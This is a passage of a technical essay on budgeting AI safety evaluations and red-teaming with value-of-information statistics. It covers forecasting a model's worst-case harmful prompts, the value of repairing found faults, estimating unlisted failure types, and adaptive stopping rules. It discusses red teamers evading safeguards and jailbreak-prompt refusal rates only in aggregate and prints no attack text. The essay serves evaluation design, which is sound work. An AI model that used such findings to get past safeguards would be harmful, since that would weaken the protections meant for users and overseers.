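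With success rates of 90% and 85%, one campaign is worth $5,000 and five are worth about $12,600, against a price of $200,000. The developer should therefore find out how well one campaign distinguishes unsafe models from acceptable ones before paying for more. If the success rate against unsafe models were 67%, as the positive control suggests, and the rate against acceptable models stayed at 10%, a single campaign would be worth $96,700. If the rate against unsafe models were instead 28%, the bottom of the interval, it would be worth almost nothing.

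A yes-or-no result also leaves out how hard the attack was. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) instead record how the number of harmful requests each red teamer fulfils grows with the time spent evading the safeguards. The developer compares these curves with the time real attackers would be willing to spend. A model that a team breaks after three months may be acceptable if those attackers would give up after two weeks.

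### The worst prompt instead of the average

Suppose one model responds harmfully to every prompt one time in a thousand, while another always responds harmfully to one prompt in a thousand and never to the rest. Both have an average failure rate of 0.1%, but an attacker who finds one of the second model's bad prompts can reuse and share it. A developer worried about this wants to know how often the model will fail on the worst prompt that people will try.

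*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates this from a much smaller test. The method starts with each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that one response to it shows the harmful behaviour, and then tracks how the highest of these probabilities grow as the number of prompts increases.

For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the top 1% have elicitation probabilities above 0.001 and the top 0.1% above 0.01. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are −6.91 and −4.61, so narrowing the group tenfold divides the logarithm by 1.5. If the pattern continues, narrowing it tenfold twice more gives −2.05. The worst prompt in 100,000 would then work about 13% of the time, although no prompt in the test worked more than about 1% of the time. The actual method fits a straight line to the ten highest probabilities, after taking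 logarithms twice. It relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima.

Jones and colleagues tested the extreme-value method on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all their test sizes, 72% were that close, but the typical error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts missed badly. A simpler method that fitted a log-normal curve to all the prompts had a typical error of about 250. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method.

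Most of these experiments measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence, which a computer can calculate without generating a response. In a smaller and more realistic experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 responses per prompt and searched them for keywords. Forecasts for the worst prompt were off by a factor of about 1.5.

Repeated runs of the same prompt add little to an estimate of the average, but this method depends on them. At $20 a run, running each of 1,000 prompts 100 times would cost $2 million, so the method suits only tests that are cheap to run and grade. The developer can save money by stopping early on prompts that are unlikely to be among the worst. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) saves runs by using the model's internal signals to identify partly written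 responses that seem to be heading towards the rare failure, and giving those more of the sampling budget. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) suggests that its more precise estimates of individual probabilities could improve the forecasts.

The forecasts can also help a red team divide its budget. Jones and colleagues considered a team that could generate attack prompts with Claude 3.5 Haiku or with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they assumed cost 10 to 100 times as much per prompt. The team wanted the most effective prompt it could find within its computing budget. Forecasts from a small trial of both generators picked the better one in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always picking the one that won more often. When the two generators' best prompts differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. The 63% figure understates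 the forecasts' value because many of the mistakes occurred where the two generators would have done about equally well.

All of this assumes that the prompts in the test and in real use come from the same source, which isn't true when attackers adapt to the model. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* also applies extreme value theory to unseen prompts, using 309 harmful requests with 25 paraphrases each. It splits the 7,725 prompts at random, so paraphrases of the same request can appear on both sides of the split, which makes the task easier than forecasting the effect of new requests.

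A rare type of prompt that behaves unlike all the others is a further problem. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) gives the probability that a test of m prompts contains none of that type and N real uses contain at least one:

(1 − ε)ᵐ × [1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ],

where ε is its share of all prompts. If ε is one in 10,000, a test of 1,000 prompts followed by 100,000 uses has a 90% chance of this outcome. Extrapolating from the other 1,000 prompts would give no warning.

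### The value of repair

The release-or-hold calculation treats the model as fixed, but red teams usually look for failures so that the developer can repair them. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) analyses this kind of testing for ordinary software. A fault that causes failures at rate q escapes T independent tests with probability (1 − q)ᵀ. If the developer removes the fault as soon as it appears, the expected failure rate after testing is q(1 − q)ᵀ.

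When q is unknown and has a Beta(a, b) prior, averaging this expression over the prior gives

expected rate left = a/(a + b + n) × P(no failures in n probes).

In the running example, the prior is Beta(0.5, 49.5). With 300 probes, the two factors are 0.5/350 = 0.143% and 37.6%. Their product is 0.054%, about 5% of the original 1%. Expected harm over 100,000 uses therefore falls from $1 million to about $54,000. For a developer that would release anyway, 300 probes costing $6,000 save about $946,000. Without repair, this developer would have no reason to test.

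| Probes | Release or hold, no repair | Perfect repair, holds by default | Perfect repair, would release anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $0 | $147,800 | $647,800 |
| 100 | $95,700 | $308,500 | $808,500 |
| 300 | $145,700 | $446,400 | $946,400 |
| 1,000 | $167,600 | $489,700 | $989,700 |

Repair adds the most value to small tests. The first 50 probes were worthless without it, but now a failure on the first probe leads to a fixed model worth $500,000, so that probe is worth $5,000 to a developer that holds by default. Some of the values with repair exceed the $178,000 ceiling on perfect information, because that ceiling applies only to the choice between releasing and holding the model as it is. At $20 per probe, the best number of probes is about 880, up from 739 without repair.

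These savings depend on strong assumptions: all serious outcomes come from one fault, the probes resemble real use, the grader notices every failure, and the repair is free, removes the whole fault and causes no new ones. Frankl and colleagues make similar assumptions and point out that real repairs may remove only part of a fault.

The assumption of a single fault matters most. If the 1% rate instead comes from ten unrelated faults, each causing failures at a known rate of 0.1%, 300 probes have a 74% chance of missing any given fault. The expected saving then falls to about $259,000.

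*Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002) extends a result from *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction* (Bishop and Bloomfield) and gives a limit, without a prior, on the failure rate expected to remain after testing and repair. Testing is likely to expose a common fault, and a very rare one does little harm if it survives, so the worst case is a fault that causes a failure about once in T tests. Even then, the expected remaining rate is below 1/(eT), where e is about 2.718, and for N faults the limit is N/(eT). With ten faults, 736 probes are enough to bring the limit below the break-even rate of 0.5%, whatever the individual failure rates. The limit still assumes perfect repair, and the developer has to know roughly how many faults there are.

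Red teamers try to find faults faster than ordinary use would. If each probe finds a fault with probability d, the expected rate left is q(1 − d)ᵀ. With q at 1% and d at 5%, 60 skilled probes remove about as much expected harm as 300 ordinary ones, so a skilled probe is worth up to about five times the price of an ordinary one. But d can be lower than q if the red team searches where users and attackers never go. Frankl and colleagues show that with several faults, the method that finds the most failures may not leave the most reliable program, because it may keep finding trivial ones. A developer also can't tell from success in a deliberate search how often a failure would occur in use, and may need a separate random sample to estimate that.

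Real repairs can be quite effective without being perfect. *ARES* (2026), a system that attacks and then retrains language models, cut the rate at which its red teaming found vulnerabilities from 63.5% to 4.3%. If repairing a discovered fault removed the same 93% of its harm, the $946,000 saving would fall to about $882,000. According to *ARES*, eliminating the remaining failures would typically make a model refuse many harmless requests, and the developer should subtract that loss from the saving too.

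Repair can continue after release if the developer can act quickly enough. In the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, red teaming continues throughout deployment and the developer has one month to correct a dangerous weakness. In one simulation, a new attack that defeats all the safeguards takes three months to push risk above the acceptable level, so a one-month deadline is soon enough. That deadline would be far too late for an attack that could do its damage in a few days.

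### Failure types nobody has listed

A Dirichlet prior needs a fixed list of categories, but a red team may find a kind of failure that isn't on the list. The developer could add an "other" category but would still have to guess how often such failures occur. Benchmarks give little help with this. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) finds only two in its review that address risks nobody has yet identified or understood.

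Ecologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many species a survey has missed. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies their methods to fuzzing, which looks for bugs by running software on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. It treats types of software behaviour as species.

The basic tool is the Good–Turing estimator, which estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a new type. The estimate is the number of types seen exactly once divided by the total number of observations. Suppose 1,000 independent probes produce 20 serious failures of eight types. Two types account for 12 of them, two types appear twice each, and four appear once. The estimated chance that the next probe reveals a new type is 4/1,000, or 0.4%. If the probes resemble real use, undiscovered types would cause about $400,000 of harm over 100,000 uses. Repairing all eight known types would leave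 the developer only just below its break-even rate of 0.5%.

The number of missing types can be estimated from how many types appeared once and how many appeared twice. A formula by the ecological statistician Anne Chao squares the first number and divides by twice the second, which gives 4²/(2 × 2) = 4 missing types. This is a lower bound, so the model has an estimated 12 or more types of failure. To get these counts, the developer has to leave every fault unrepaired until the end of the sample, because a repaired fault can't appear a second time.

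The estimates are rough when failures are rare. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee that the Good–Turing estimate from 1,000 observations is within about 16 percentage points of the truth, with 95% confidence. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) finds a worst-case average squared error of about 0.61/n, which implies a typical error of about 2.5 points at n = 1,000. Both figures allow for populations made up mostly of rare types. The likely error in the example is closer to 0.3 points, which is still large relative to an estimate of 0.4%.

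After a clean run, the estimator puts the chance of a new kind of failure at zero, which is too optimistic. Böhme's approach avoids this by counting all distinct behaviours, harmful or not. A new kind of failure would also be a new behaviour, so the chance of a new behaviour is an upper limit on the chance of a new kind of failure. If 30 of 1,000 responses show a behaviour seen only once, this limit is about 3%. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the idea to situations that a test has covered only a few times, since one or two tests of a situation are hardly better than none.

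To decide whether to buy more probes, the developer must forecast how many new types they would reveal. *Rediscovery of Good-Turing estimators via Bayesian nonparametrics* (2014) covers Bayesian models that make such forecasts and allow an unlimited number of types. The simplest is the Dirichlet process, which extends the Dirichlet prior in this way. After F failures, the next one is of a new type with probability c/(c + F), where c is a constant. Setting c to 5 fits the example well, since it implies about 8.5 types among the first 20 failures. Another 1,000 probes would cost $20,000, produce about 20 more failures and reveal about three new types. The probes are worth buying if finding and repairing a new type saves more than about $6,700 on average.

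These methods also assume independent probes, an assumption that adaptation violates. Böhme tested them on six programs with a fuzzer that builds new inputs from its earlier discoveries. In the first 12 hours, forecasts of how many program paths it would discover were off by −20% to +50%. After 18 hours they were within 2%, because discoveries had slowed and the fuzzer was changing its behaviour less. A human red team with a few hundred probes is probably still in the unreliable early phase. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) suggests measuring the bias by comparing predictions with results during a campaign. A red team could do this by forecasting, halfway through, how many new types it will find in the second half.

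Even a good estimate covers only the failures that the team's methods could find. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) reports that English benchmarks miss harms that a current open-weight model produces when prompted in other languages. An English-speaking team could keep probing until it stopped finding new types of failure, and its estimate of the remaining failures would approach zero without including any of these harms. At that point, the developer should spend its next $20,000 on people who speak other languages and use the model in other settings.

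## Simulating the value and buying items in stages

A real evaluation usually has several complications at once. Its items may be related, its grader may make mistakes, and its prompts may differ from real use. No formula so far covers all three. A developer can still estimate the value of such a test by simulating it thousands of times and finding the best decision after each simulated result.

### A recipe

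For a release decision and a planned test of n items, the program does the following:

1. Draw one possible truth from the prior. This includes the rate of serious outcomes in real use and anything else the developer is unsure of, such as the deployment gap, the correlation within families and the grader's error rates.
2. Record what releasing and holding the model would pay at that rate.
3. Shift the rate by the deployment gap to get the rate in the test. Shifting the log-odds keeps the rate between 0 and 1.
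4. Draw a separate rate for each family of items around the test rate, then draw an outcome for each item.
5. Pass the outcomes through the grader, so that it misses some serious outcomes and flags some harmless ones.
6. Update on the graded results alone, to find the expected payoff of each action.
7. Choose the action with the higher expected payoff and record that payoff.
8. Repeat all this thousands of times, average the recorded payoffs, and subtract the expected payoff of the best action without a test.

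The answer is the EVSI of n items. The best sample size is the n with the highest EVSI after subtracting the cost of the items, which we can find by running the program for several values of n.

In the release-or-hold example, 300 independent and perfectly graded items are worth $145,700. If they come in 12 families of 25, with a correlation of 0.1 and beta-distributed family rates, their value falls to about $124,000. If the items are independent but the grader misses one serious outcome in five, their value falls to about $135,000. In both cases the developer can release only if it observes no serious outcomes, whereas with independent and perfectly graded items it could also release after observing one.

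The same steps can account for other flaws. *Calculating the Expected Value of Sample Information accounting for missing data* (2026) builds realistic patterns of missing data into simulated medical studies, and a developer could simulate agent runs that crash or time out in the same way.

### Why the update is slow, and two shortcuts

With a beta prior and independent items, step 6 takes one line of arithmetic. Otherwise, the obvious method is to run a second simulation inside the first. For each simulated result, the program draws thousands of rates consistent with it and averages their payoffs. With 10,000 simulated tests and 10,000 draws for each, a single sample size requires 100 million draws. Strong, Brennan and Oakley (2013), in *Fast efficient computation of expected value of sample information*, blame this computational burden for the small number of published EVSI analyses.

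Nested simulation can also give biased estimates and converge more slowly than ordinary simulation, because it applies a nonlinear function to a noisy inner average (*Optimal experimental design*, 2024). In a release decision, that function picks the larger payoff, so it tends to favor whichever action had lucky draws, which inflates the estimated value of the test.

Regression avoids the inner simulation. Suppose the program has simulated 100,000 tests of 300 items and recorded, for each test, the number of serious outcomes and the true payoff of release. The average payoff of release among tests with the same number of serious outcomes is the expected payoff that step 6 requires.

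When it takes several numbers to describe the results, such as the number of flags and the number of families with a flag, few simulated tests will match exactly, so the program fits a smooth curve that predicts the payoff from those numbers. The numbers must include everything in the results that bears on the decision. *General-Purpose Methods for Simulating Survival Data for Expected Value of Sample Information* describes this method for medical decisions, and *Value of Information* extends it to estimates under squared error, where the regression's residual variance gives the loss that remains after the test. The free R package voi, described in *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*, does these calculations from a single set of simulated values.

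Moment matching, from Heath, Manaolopoulou and Baio (2016), in *Efficient Monte Carlo Estimation of the Expected Value of Sample Information*, starts from the payoffs at rates drawn from the prior. Before a test, the expected payoff that the developer will hold afterward has the same mean as these payoffs but a smaller spread. The program therefore pulls each payoff towards the mean until the spread is right, then averages the results, counting negative ones as zero because the developer would hold. Finding the right spread takes only about 30 nested simulations. In the running example it takes none, because the variance shrinks by exactly n/(n + 50):

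| Items | Exact EVSI | Moment matching |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | $0 | $57,500 |
| 100 | $95,700 | $100,300 |
| 300 | $145,700 | $146,000 |
| 1,000 | $167,600 | $167,500 |

Moment matching is far more accurate than the normal approximation because it keeps the prior's skewed shape. But it treats the result as continuous, so it still gives a large value to a worthless 50-item test. Heath and colleagues suggest using it for samples of more than 20, though the minimum is higher when failures are rare.

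They tested moment matching on a model of two medical treatments with four uncertain inputs. For one proposed trial, nested simulation took 2.4 days and regression took 8.4 seconds. The nested part of moment matching took about 4 to 6 seconds. The moment matching estimates agreed well with those from the other two methods, apart from a slight upward bias for one trial, but they were less reliable for trials with a small EVSI.

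### Noise in the average

Even with perfect updates, an average over simulated tests is noisy. With 300 items in the running example, the standard deviation of the recorded payoff is about $166,000, so 10,000 simulated tests give a standard error of about $1,700.

The noise can be much worse when few results would change the decision. Friedli, Papaioannou and Straub (2026), in *The Last Expectation*, compare two ways of calculating the same value. One averages the gain over the default action across simulated results. The other averages the payoff of the best action, then subtracts the default's expected payoff, which the program already knows. The two agree on average, but their errors can be very different. For a decision about reinforcing a slope, with 100 simulated measurements per estimate, the standard deviations were:

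| Value being estimated | Averaging the gains | Averaging the best payoffs | Weighted mix of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 80,000 | 19,600 | 9,100 | 4,800 |
| About 1,200 | 1,000 | 26,400 | 900 |

In the second row, averaging the best payoffs gives an error over twenty times as large as the value. Friedli and colleagues recommend the weighted mix as a default. When only rare measurements would change the decision, they suggest simulating those more often and giving each less weight. In an example about a growing crack, where the value was about 1,000, this reduced the standard deviation from about 1,800 to 190.

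If the default is to hold the model and holding has a value of zero, the two calculations are identical. A developer whose default is to release the model has to choose between them and should use the mix.

### Testing the code against known answers

A wrong simulation still produces a plausible dollar figure. The closed forms are therefore useful even when they don't fit the real test. With no families, deployment gap or grader errors, the program should reproduce these values:

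| Test case | Correct EVSI |
|---|---|
| Accurate estimate, 655 items | $184,600 |
| Release or hold, 50 items | $0 |
| Release or hold, 300 items | $145,700 |
| Release or hold, very large sample | Just under $178,000 |

If the program returns $178,000 at every sample size, it is probably choosing the action from the true rate in step 1 instead of from the results. If it returns a substantial value for 50 items, the update is too noisy or too smooth. The developer can then add one complication at a time. For an estimate from 1,129 items in families of 25, with a correlation of 0.1, the answer should be at least $172,700, which is the result of the formula for related items that uses only the overall average.

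### A close parallel in medicine

In *The expected value of sample information calculations for external validation*, Sadatsafavi, Vickers and colleagues (2024) calculate the value of testing a medical risk model on more patients. Their model predicts a patient's risk of dying within 30 days of a heart attack. Doctors can treat everyone, no one, or only patients whose predicted risk is above a threshold. The threshold also sets how much each kind of error counts. At a 2% threshold, missing one patient who needed treatment is as bad as treating 49 who didn't.

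They start with data on 500 patients. At the 2% threshold, testing the model on another 500 provides 80% of the value of perfect information. Across the roughly 800,000 heart attacks in the US each year, this gain is equivalent to correctly identifying 804 more high-risk patients or avoiding about 39,400 unnecessary treatments. At thresholds of 5% and 10%, more data have no value because the existing data make the best choice clear.

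A developer could apply this method almost unchanged to a safety monitor that flags conversations for human review. The options would be to review every conversation, none, or only the flagged ones. Sadatsafavi and colleagues do not convert their values into money or propose a rule for the best sample size, so the developer would have to put a price on reviews and harm.

They also give a third shortcut for the update, which works with any prior the developer can draw from. The program keeps one set of draws and weights each draw by the probability that it would produce the simulated results. The calculation is harder if the developer will use the new data to retrain the monitor. *Expected value of sample information calculations for risk prediction model development* refits the risk model in every simulated study.

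### Buying in stages

So far the developer has bought every item before looking at any results. It could instead buy in batches and decide after each one whether to continue. The best staged plan is worth at least as much as a fixed plan with the same maximum, because the developer could always ignore the early results and buy everything. This assumes that checking between batches has no drawbacks, such as delays or lost bulk discounts.

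With a maximum of 300 items, the developer in the running example releases only if the test finds zero or one serious outcome, so it can stop testing at the second. The test has a 46% chance of stopping early, and when it does, it ends after about 117 items on average. This plan leads to the same decisions as the fixed test but uses 215 items on average, which saves about $1,700.

The savings are larger with a maximum of 739 items, the best fixed sample:

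| Plan | Average items | Net gain |
|---|---|---|
| Buy all 739 | 739 | $149,500 |
| Stop at the fourth serious outcome | 522 | $153,800 |
| Also stop and release if the first 400 items are clean | 410 | $155,500 |

After 400 clean items, the other 339 would cost $6,780, and even perfect information would be worth only about $6,600.

To find the best plan, a program works backwards from the maximum number of items. Each state consists of the number of items bought and the number of serious outcomes seen. At the maximum, a state's value is the higher of the values of releasing and holding. At each earlier step, the developer can also pay $20 for another item and move to one of two possible next states, so the program takes the highest of three values. With a maximum of 739 items, there are 274,170 states, which a computer can handle easily.

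*A Pragmatic Bayesian Adaptive Trial Design Based on the Value of Information* (Dymock, Marsh and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simpler rule for clinical trials, which is to continue at each check if the next batch is worth more than it costs. It suggests first comparing the cost with the value of perfect information. In the running example, perfect information is worth about $2,100 after three serious outcomes in the first 100 items. Release would then require more than 550 further clean items, costing over $11,000, so the developer should stop.

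Looking only one batch ahead can end a test too early, though. Suppose the first 100 items include one serious outcome. Another 100 items are worth nothing, because even a clean batch would leave the expected rate at 0.6%. But another 400 are worth about $39,100 and cost $8,000. Dymock and colleagues prove that allowing for later batches can never lower the value of continuing, but each extra batch multiplies the computation. With 1,000 simulated datasets per batch, looking three batches ahead requires a billion simulations. A precaution that needs less computation is to check the value of several larger batches before stopping.

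Medical trials give some idea of the savings. *Cost-effective clinical trial design* applied a value-based stopping rule to data from ProFHER, a completed trial. On average, the rule would have reduced the sample by 38% but the research budget by only about 13%. The rule had a 92% chance of leading to the same recommendation. A developer with high set-up costs should expect a similar difference between the percentage of items saved and the percentage of money saved.

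Staging also requires results to arrive in time. *Value-adaptive clinical trial designs for efficient delivery of publicly funded trials* points out that a trial can't stop early if it has recruited everyone before the first results come in. A developer has the same problem if it runs every item overnight and then waits a week for human grades. It could still grade the responses in stages, which would save money if grading is the main expense.

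A fixed test, or no test, can also be the better choice. In *The performance of a Bayesian value-based sequential clinical trial design*, a study of the HERO trial, staged buying was best when the expected difference between treatments was below about £12,000 in either direction, and no trial was worth running above about £16,000.

### Choosing the next prompt

Buying in stages also lets a developer choose which prompt to run next. In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025, revised 2026), Kher, Wu and colleagues estimate how many prompts in a fixed benchmark have a pass rate above a threshold, such as 90%. They give each prompt its own pass rate, with a beta prior. After every run, their algorithm calculates how much one more run of each prompt should reduce the variance of that count, and picks the prompt with the largest reduction.

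Compared with running the prompts in turn, this needed 43–44% fewer runs on two agent benchmarks, ALFWorld and GAIA. On MT-Bench, where a judge compares two models' answers, it needed over 50% fewer. An extension that uses a Dirichlet prior to handle answers with several grades saved 81–88% in a study of automated judges.

The algorithm gained little on JailbreakBench at a threshold of 95%. GPT-4o mini refused most of the 100 harmful prompts almost every time, but under a uniform prior, it takes 44 refusals in a row to be 90% sure that a prompt's refusal rate is above 95%. Almost every prompt therefore kept needing more runs, and the algorithm had no small group of uncertain prompts to concentrate on. Ten refusals in a row are enough for a threshold of 80%, and the algorithm saved 54–84% on the same benchmark at thresholds of 80% or below.

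These savings apply only to questions about the benchmark's own prompts, not about the wider population of prompts. The algorithm also doesn't account for payoffs, so money may be spent reducing uncertainty that doesn't affect the release decision.

Choosing items adaptively doesn't always help. In *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Hsu and Shekhar (2026) used older models' results to pick informative questions for a new model. Choosing questions uniformly at random sometimes worked better, partly because the predictions from older models were inaccurate.

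### Stopping on precision or on value

An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 5% chance of missing the true rate if the evaluator calculates it once, at a sample size chosen in advance. If the evaluator recalculates it after every item and stops when the result looks good enough, the chance of a miss is higher, because a misleading streak at any point can end the test.

A Bayesian posterior depends on the data and the prior, but not on the reason for stopping. AISI's Optstop relies on this. In *Knowing When to Stop* (August 2026), Optstop cut the number of planned runs by 57–97% across nine tests, and its scores differed from those of the full runs by 0.006 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. But in a simulation, its 94% intervals contained the true value only about 80% of the time. A developer that trusts the model behind the intervals may accept this low coverage, but a regulator may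 not.

Precision can also be the wrong target. Those nine tests stopped when the 97% interval was less than 5 percentage points wide. The prior in the running example meets that standard before the first item, even though the break-even rate is only 0.5%. As a safeguard, Optstop multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target when the estimated rate is below 1%. Even so, the test could stop with an interval almost one percentage point wide.

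Anytime-valid methods guarantee coverage no matter when the evaluator stops, and they don't need a prior. *CELEUS* (June 2026) does this with e-processes, which work like a gambler betting against a proposed failure rate. The gambler starts with $1. If the proposed rate is correct, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%. The 95% interval contains every rate the gambler has bet against without reaching $20.

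*CELEUS* reached its target precision with 54–62% fewer graded items than other methods. But it first runs the model on every item in the pool, so it mainly saves on grading. The size of the pool also limits how precisely it can estimate results on new items. If half of the 5% error allowance is used for this uncertainty, a pool of 1,000 items adds 4.7 percentage points to each side of the interval. Reducing the addition to half a point would take a pool of about 88,000 items.

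| Method | What ends the test |
|---|---|
| Optstop | A narrow or stable Bayesian interval |
| CELEUS | A narrow anytime-valid interval |
| Dymock and colleagues | The next batch is worth less than it costs |
| GittinsEval | More testing is worth less than it costs |

*Efficient Cost-Aware LLM Evaluation via Bayesian Bandit Gittins Indices* (Xie, He and Cao, 2026) presents GittinsEval, a method for choosing the best of several model configurations. For each configuration, it calculates how good the alternatives would have to be for further testing to stop being worthwhile, then tests the configuration with the highest threshold. With a suitable price on testing, it typically stops after spending 1–10% of the cost of testing everything. Xie and colleagues prove that the underlying rule is optimal if the developer may recommend only fully tested configurations and scores are approximately normal.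 The method is designed to find a capable model, so a safety version would need payoffs for harm.

The developer can stop buying items when more are no longer worth their price, then report an anytime-valid interval, which remains correct under that stopping rule. Outsiders can use the interval without accepting the developer's prior or payoffs.

### When to fix the budget in advance

Contracts often require a fixed budget because a red team or grading company has to reserve staff and may charge for them even if the test ends early. The contract can still set a maximum price and a lower fee for stopping early. In the running example, the developer would approve up to $14,780 and expect to spend about $8,200.

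Preregistration means publishing the plan before seeing any data. The plan can have stages if it includes the exact stopping rule. *Expected Value of Sample Information to Guide the Design* (Flight, Julious and colleagues, 2021) shows how to calculate EVSI for trials that use conventional stopping rules, so a developer can value a staged plan even when someone else has chosen the rule.

Outside evaluators have another reason to fix the test's size or stopping rule in advance. A developer that controls when the test ends can stop as soon as the results favour release. In the running example, that could be after 51 clean items. A model with a true serious-outcome rate of 1%, twice the break-even rate, has a 60% chance of completing 51 items without a serious outcome. The evaluator should therefore control the stopping rule, or complete a minimum number of items before either side can end the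 test.

Results from fixed tests are also easier to compare. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 119 papers, notes that adaptive tests give different models different items, can take longer, and need complete logs to be reproducible. When two models perform similarly, an adaptive test may also need almost the whole benchmark.

### Judging a submitted budget

A manager, auditor or regulator can ask these questions about a proposed budget:

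- Which results would change the decision, and who has agreed to act on them?
- Could the best possible result of this size justify that change?
- Whose losses do the payoffs include?
- How do the EVSI and the best sample size change under other reasonable priors?
- What counts as one independent item, and where does the estimate of correlation come from?
- How large are the assumed deployment gap and grader errors, and would reducing them be worth more than buying extra items?
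- Does the code reproduce the known answers for simple cases?
- What are the maximum cost and the stopping rule, and who applies the rule?
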